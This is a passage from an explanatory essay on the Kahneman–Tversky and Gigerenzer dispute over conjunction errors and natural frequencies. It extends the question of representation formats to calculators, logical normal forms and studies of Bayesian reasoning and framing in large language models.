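They also gave Stanford students a version of the Linda problem about 1,000 women. When each student estimated the numbers of both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. When separate groups made the two estimates, the group estimating feminist bank tellers gave significantly higher numbers.

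Gigerenzer accepted that frequency judgements can fail, and said that he and his colleagues had published models of when they do. But he denied that the two groups' estimates contradicted each other, because no student had made both. Kahneman and Tversky thought that, by this reasoning, a trial could not show one drug to be better than another unless some patients took both.

Resemblance provides an explanation for the difference between the groups. But to know whether a person can apply the conjunction rule, we have to look at people who had a chance to apply it. Most people who saw both categories and estimated frequencies did apply it.

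Gigerenzer's second complaint was that "representativeness" is a label that does not describe a process. Kahneman and Tversky had written that frequencies help because they make the correct answer "transparent". Gigerenzer compared this explanation to that of Molière's doctor, who says opium makes people sleepy because it has sleep-inducing properties. Kahneman and Tversky replied that psychology has useful principles that do not specify every case, such as the rule that we see similar shapes as a group.

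Gigerenzer's reply argues that counting errors is unproductive, because a researcher who understands how people reason can design problems that they will solve and problems that they will fail. It is therefore misleading to treat an error rate of 91% or 22% as a measure of a person's ability alone, since it also depends on the problem.

The two sides also agreed more than their tone suggests. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that they had never thought of heuristics as independent of how a problem is represented. Collins concludes that they and Gigerenzer largely agreed about the effects of frequencies, and that Gigerenzer was strongest when he asked for better models.

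### An experiment that both sides designed

Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer, suspected that people misread the word "and" in the 1996 experiment. "We invited friends and colleagues" means everyone who is either. If "bank tellers and active feminists" means both groups added together, a high estimate is correct. Hertwig gave the problem to students in Munich, with 30 in each group. Out of 1,000 women, the average estimate was 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". With the clearer wording "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average was only 125.

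Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, call this an adversarial collaboration. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to one category. Kahneman and Hertwig mainly disagreed about the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as two groups added together. Hertwig predicted that people would no longer give estimates that were too high, and Kahneman predicted that they still would.

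Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study online with 1,032 people. The table shows the average estimates.

| Category | Experiment 1: one unrelated category added | Experiment 2: nothing added | Experiment 3: five categories added, and ranked first | 2021 replication: nothing added |
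|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 58.4 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| "Bank tellers and feminists" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| "Bank tellers and are feminists" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's in the second. Nobody had expected the unrelated categories to matter. Kahneman suggested that people rely on resemblance when they compare categories, but think more carefully when they see only one. Hertwig pointed out that the added categories in the third experiment had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the estimate for "and are". He accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override this heuristic.

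The replication used the design of the second experiment, which had favoured Hertwig, but with about 250 people in each group. This time both phrases led to estimates about twice as high as for bank tellers alone, so the ambiguity of "and" is probably not the main cause. The effect didn't extend to a second story from 2001, about a rebellious man called James, which Chandrashekar and colleagues also used. Participants gave slightly lower estimates for "Republicans and artists" than for Republicans.

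These experiments compare separate groups. In *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure*, Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008) noticed a flaw in the earlier comparisons where each person saw all the statements. The frequency versions mentioned 100 women and asked for numbers, while the probability versions mentioned no group and asked people to rank the statements. Neace and colleagues mentioned 100 women in every version.

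| Task | Broke the rule, Experiment 1 | Broke the rule, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the statements by probability | 87.9% | 82.4% |
| Estimate each probability from 0% to 100% | 56.3% | 71.4% |
| Estimate how many of the 100 women | 57.1% | 33.3% |

Frequencies had no advantage over numerical probabilities in the first experiment but a large one in the second, where participants filled in blanks of the form "__ out of __". The blanks may have helped people see all three answers as parts of the same hundred. Each version had only 30 to 40 students, so the results are too unstable to show how much of the fall from 91% to 22% was due to frequencies.

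### Are people "natural frequentists"?

The 2010 LessWrong essay *So You Think You're a Bayesian?* draws a much stronger conclusion from Gigerenzer's work. It covers the Linda problem, the disease problem from Harvard, and overconfidence. It argues that the usual errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies, so people must be "natural frequentists", whose minds store uncertainty as counts.

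The evidence on overconfidence comes from questions such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants. In one of Gigerenzer's experiments, people were 67% confident in their answers on average, but only 52% of the answers were correct. When he asked how many of 50 questions they had answered correctly, their estimates averaged 52%, and the true figure was 53%.

Readers raised several objections in the comments. One quoted a research review that found that frequencies sometimes improve judgement, sometimes worsen it and often make no difference. Another thought that the frequency version of the disease problem was easier only because it stated the data in a form closer to the question. A third asked how frequencies could explain anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A fourth said that real-life problems do not come in the format we would like, so we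 have to learn to deal with them.

The author later withdrew the argument because of Kahneman and Tversky's 1996 article, the joint experiments with Hertwig, and a study by Tentori, Bonini and Osherson. In that study, most people understood "and" correctly but still broke the conjunction rule, about as often with frequencies as with probabilities. The author now thought that when frequencies help, they do so by making it clear that one group is part of another, but did not consider the question fully settled.

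The withdrawal does not affect the narrower argument about formats. We can accept that 8 out of 103 is easier to work out than .008 divided by .10304 without believing that the mind stores uncertainty in counts.

### Notation and the meaning of probability

The word "frequentist" is also used for two different claims. One is that people calculate more easily with numbers written as counts than as percentages. The other is about what probability is. For a strict frequentist such as Richard von Mises, only groups have probabilities, and the chance that one particular woman has cancer "has no meaning at all". The LessWrong essay distinguishes these claims and adds in a footnote that the way people think does not show which theory of probability is correct.

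Gigerenzer used the second claim against Kahneman and Tversky. If single events have no probabilities, people who choose the second statement about Linda cannot have broken a law of probability. Kahneman and Tversky answered that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that most people would call the opposite judgment a mistake. Gigerenzer replied that if a patient is close to death, a sensible person might take the question to mean this week or the rest of the year. His reply is a good point about how people understand questions, but it does not show that the original comparison is meaningless.

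Kahneman and Tversky also imagined a surgeon who is 99% confident that a patient will recover completely, but who is right only 75% of the time at that level of confidence. The patient has reason to be upset, whichever theory of probability is correct.

Gigerenzer's position may be milder than it sounds. According to *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, he does not deny that standards exist for judging single cases, but complains that researchers took them for granted. In his 1996 reply, he writes that everyone is free to hold Kahneman and Tversky's view of probability, but he objects to using it to diagnose errors in other people.

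The argument about notation and the frequentist argument cannot both excuse the same wrong answer. The argument about notation requires the probability version of the mammography problem to have a correct answer, 7.8%, which people would find more easily with counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage accept this when they call the formulas for probabilities and counts mathematically equivalent. For a strict frequentist, a question about one woman's probability has no answer, so someone who says 80% has not failed at anything, and a better format could not reveal an ability to answer it correctly.

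## Does the point hold for computers and language models?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage made their 1995 argument about any "system", and illustrated it with a pocket calculator before they turned to people. A calculator is a good test case because its engineers know exactly which format it uses.

### From the keys to the display

Suppose someone types 31 × 3 into a calculator that works in binary. The keys supply decimal digits, so the calculator has to convert the numbers before and after it multiplies:

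1. It stores the digit 3 as 11.
2. When the digit 1 arrives, the 3 turns out to mean thirty. The calculator multiplies the stored number by ten and adds 1, which gives 11111.
3. It multiplies 11111 by 11 by adding 11111 and 111110. The result is 1011101.
4. It divides this by ten (1010 in binary), which gives 1001 with a remainder of 11. These are nine and three, so the display shows 93.

Only step 3 is the multiplication the user asked for. Other calculators store each decimal digit separately, so that 31 becomes 0011 0001, and multiply digit by digit as children do at school. These calculators need hardly any conversion. Users cannot tell the difference, because both kinds of calculator show 93.

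Gigerenzer and Hoffrage write that a calculator's algorithms are "tuned to Arabic numbers as input data", which is true of the calculator as a whole. But if it works in binary, its multiplication algorithm is designed for binary numbers, and only the converter needs Arabic ones. The presentation format then differs from the processing format in every calculation, and the answers are still right. A mismatch does no harm as long as the conversion between the formats is reliable. People who read percentages and imagine 1,000 women convert the numbers this way, but most of the Regensburg students who received percentages did not.

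Converters can also lose information. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. A program that adds 0.1 ten times in a row usually gets 0.9999999999999999.

A few extra operations add almost no time on a computer, but in some problems the representation can determine whether the computer finds the answer in a reasonable time.

### One logical function in two forms

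Adnan Darwiche and Pierre Marquis studied such problems in "A Knowledge Compilation Map" (2002). They compared many ways of storing a logical function, a rule that turns several yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. For each form, they asked how compact it is and which questions a computer can answer from it quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the stored formula.

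Imagine a host who has to decide whether to invite Ana, Ben and Cleo. At least one of Ana and Ben must come. If Ana comes, Cleo must come too. Ben and Cleo cannot both come. The host can write these rules as a list of conditions that must all hold:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

The host can also list the guest lists that are acceptable:

(A and not B and C) or (not A and B and not C)

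Both formulas describe the same function, so they are informationally equivalent. Logicians call the list of conditions a conjunctive normal form and the list of acceptable cases a disjunctive normal form.

A computer can quickly tell from the list of cases whether an acceptable guest list exists, since it only has to find one entry that does not contradict itself. With the list of conditions, it has to search. For example, if Ana comes, Cleo must come, so Ben cannot, and this meets every condition. The search is easy with three guests, but nobody knows a method that is quick for every long list of conditions.

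The opposite happens if the host asks whether every possible guest list is acceptable. A computer can answer this quickly from the list of conditions, because the answer is no if any single condition, such as "A or B", can fail. No known method is quick for every list of cases. The better form depends on the question, as with Simon's lists and arrays.

The claim that no quick method exists rests on the unproven assumption that P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but cannot always find one quickly. Many computer scientists also relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to search such lists of conditions grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 (Computational Complexity, 2026). The search therefore takes less time than most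 experts had believed, but nobody has shown that it can be quick in Darwiche and Marquis's sense.

The host could also convert the conditions into a list of cases. Suppose there are 20 couples and at least one person from each must come. That rule takes 20 conditions, but the shortest equivalent list of cases doubles with each couple and has 1,048,576 entries. The proof relies on no unproved assumption. The table of counts for medical tests also doubled with each test, reaching 2,048 numbers for ten tests.

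A long conversion can still be worthwhile if the converted form is reasonably short and will be used to answer many questions. The computer does the slow work once, in advance, which computer scientists call knowledge compilation. The old physician in the 1995 paper did something similar when she sorted the patients she had seen over her lifetime before the new one arrived.

The logical example supports the general argument more strongly than the Bayesian one does. Using counts in the mammography problem saves three operations, but for lists of conditions and cases, the difference in work can grow without limit as the problem gets longer.

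### Asking a language model for natural frequencies

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it answers a question by producing one piece after another. Nobody designed a format for storing "1%" or "10 out of 1,000" in the model, so researchers cannot look up its processing format as they could for a calculator. They can read the steps a model writes before its answer, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage read their students' notes, but those steps may not reflect everything the model computes.

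Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 the mammography problem in counts. It converted the counts back into probabilities, as almost half of the Regensburg students did, and set up Bayes' theorem. It then mistakenly added 8/1,000 to 95/990, which are fractions of different groups. This mistake amounts to the rare-event shortcut and hardly matters here, because the total is 0.104 instead of 0.103.

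Two years later, Araya (2025) explicitly asked models to use Gigerenzer's method in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations*. In Araya's puzzle for schoolchildren, a girl has hidden a card in one of three books, one of which is next to a cat. The card is next to the cat 90% of the time. The cat says "It is not next to me". The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it is not. In 100 cases, the card is next to the cat in 90, and the cat denies it in 18 of these. In 9 of the other 10 cases, the cat truthfully says the card is elsewhere. The card is therefore next to the cat in 18 of the 27 cases in which the cat says it is not, or 67%.

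In February 2025, Araya gave this puzzle to Gemini Flash 2.0, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 with four prompts. The first contained only the puzzle. The second also included a request for Gigerenzer's "Natural frequencies" strategy, the third a request for 100 plastic blocks, and the fourth a request for blocks in two colours and an explanation for a 12-year-old.

| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.0 | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
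|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle only | Right book once, wrong book once | Wrong book | Right book, using Bayes' theorem |
| Natural frequencies | Right book, but mostly in percentages and with faulty reasoning | Right, first with Bayes' theorem and then with 1,000 cases | Right book, but a probability of 50% |
| Blocks added | Right book, but counted the 18 and left out the 9 | Right, with cases | Right, with Bayes' theorem and then with blocks |
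| Colours added | Right book, but left out the 9 again | Right, with blocks and colours | Right, with blocks but the wrong colours |

None of the models used counts without being asked. When asked, they often went back to percentages partway through, and DeepSeek R1 wrote 7,344 words of working in response to the second prompt. Araya compares this to the "phobia" that Weber and colleagues suspected in their students, but a model can use a format rarely without being afraid of it. Araya's more useful suggestion is that models learn mostly from edited expert writing, which usually uses probabilities.

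The test used only one puzzle and 13 responses. The models chose the right book in two of four attempts with the puzzle alone and in all nine with the longer prompts, but this does not show that counting helped, because Gigerenzer's name may have signalled that the puzzle was about base rates. Gemini Flash 2.0 also chose the right book with faulty reasoning. Every prompt gave the information in percentages, so Araya tested whether models would convert it, not whether they would do better if given counts.

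### Summaries, single events and pictures

Natural frequencies summarise cases that someone has already counted. Zaroukian's *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions* tested what happens when a model has to do the counting. In November 2024, Zaroukian gave GPT-4o mini the results of 100 coin flips, either as a summary ("70 times it came up heads, 30 times it came up tails") or as a list of single results. Other prompts described drawing black and white balls from a bag. Each prompt asked the model to predict the next result or the next ten.

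The best strategy is to predict the more common result every time. GPT-4o mini almost always did this when making a single prediction. When making ten, it chose the more common result 81% of the time for coins and 84% for balls. In the 160 responses with ten predictions, summaries had no overall advantage over lists, but the effect of the format differed between coins and balls.

However, GPT-4o mini usually counted the lists wrongly. It once reported 62 black and 48 white balls, a total of 110. *Can We Count on LLMs?* by Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) found the same weakness when GPT-4 counted how often a word such as "mango" appeared in a list. For lists of 40 items, the correct count averaged 20.6 and GPT-4's answers averaged 18.5. An approximate count is enough to predict that heads will come up more often than tails, which may be why the format mattered little in Zaroukian's experiment.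 A Bayesian problem that requires exact counts would be a harder test.

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, compared text with images by asking nine models to estimate lengths, positions and distances. Here too, the better format depended on the task. Most models did better with text, but in a maze task, where the text was a long description of a path, most did better with the image. GPT-5 Mini was nearly perfect with text even in the maze, but it made poor use of the image when given both.

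### Stating a probability and using it

The form of the answer can matter as much as the form of the information. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) tested this with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The latest version of the study covers models available in late 2025.

In one example, 18% of a hospital's health staff work in surgical wards. Of these surgical staff, 8% have burnout and 13% have anxiety. Among the other staff, the figures are 16% and 10%. Sam works at the hospital, but we do not know where. The chance that Sam has burnout is .18 × 8% + .82 × 16% = 14.6%, and the chance of anxiety is 10.5%.

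Llama-3.3-70B chose the correct probability of anxiety from a list of answers almost every time. But when Mondal and colleagues asked it to complete a sentence naming Sam's most likely condition, it gave "anxiety" a probability of 99%. It then wrote out the correct figures for both conditions and still concluded that anxiety was more likely. The other models showed similar gaps in many of the tests.

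Choosing from the list takes one weighted average, while completing the sentence takes one for each condition and then a comparison, with no space to write any of them down first. So although the example shows that a model can state a probability correctly and not use it, part of the gap may come from the extra steps.

GPT-5 makes fewer errors of this kind in the probabilities it states. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked it about political events. The probabilities it gave for an event happening and not happening almost always added up to 100%. It sometimes judged a combination of two events more probable than one of them, as people do in the Linda problem, but never more probable than each of them.

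However, a model whose numbers are coherent may still give inconsistent advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. They described the same risk either as a gain ("60% chance of a favorable outcome") or as a loss (a 40% chance of not achieving it). The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases overall, including 33.4% for GPT-5, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.3% for GPT-4o mini. Models rarely switched from "yes" to "no", and the most common change was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording.

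Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies with three of the models, whose recommendations had changed in 34.2% of cases. Telling the models to work out the other probability and consider both reduced this to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced it to 6.7%, about as much as answers vary when a model receives the same prompt twice. The conversion takes a single subtraction, but recommendations changed much less often when the researchers did it for the models. Most of these decisions have no correct answer, so the study measures consistency, not accuracy.

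### Familiar notation or fewer steps?

A format can help a language model because it requires less calculation or because the model's training text contained many similar examples. Gigerenzer's argument is about calculation, so a good test has to separate these two explanations.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared tasks that take the same amount of work but differ in how common they are. GPT-4 did well at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poorly at a similar formula with no common use. It translated 42% of sentences correctly into the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% into a rare one. Both versions follow equally simple rules, so the difference comes from training, not the number of steps. McCoy and colleagues tested models from 2023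 and 2024, and their exact figures are a poor guide to newer ones.

Training can also improve Bayesian reasoning without changing the format of the information. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes models that recommended flights to simulated users over five rounds and often stopped improving after the first. Google researchers then trained Gemma and Qwen models to imitate a program that uses Bayes' rule. The trained models agreed with the program about 80% of the time, and they also did better at recommending hotels and products, which they had not trained on.

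Nobody appears to have published a controlled test that gives a current model the same Bayesian problem in both probabilities and natural frequencies. Studies of Bayesian reasoning in models often use only one format. For example, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked for every estimate as a percentage. The closest recent comparison, by Zhang and colleagues, has no base rates to combine and no counts.

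A fair test of a language model would need new problems. The mammography problem has been in print since 1982, so a model could reproduce the answer, 7.8%, from its training data. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about well-known framing problems.

The 1995 menus would help researchers separate the effects of training from those of calculation. Both the standard and short menus can use probabilities, so the notation stays the same while the number of operations falls from five to one. If a model does better with the short menu, the simpler calculation is the likely reason, although textbooks may also contain more examples of one menu than the other. To test the effect of familiarity, researchers could keep the counts and steps the same but use a less common notation, such as Roman numerals.

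Experiments would also have to control how much working the models can write. A model that writes out each step or runs a program can do five operations as reliably as two, so the number of steps should matter most when a model has to answer immediately.
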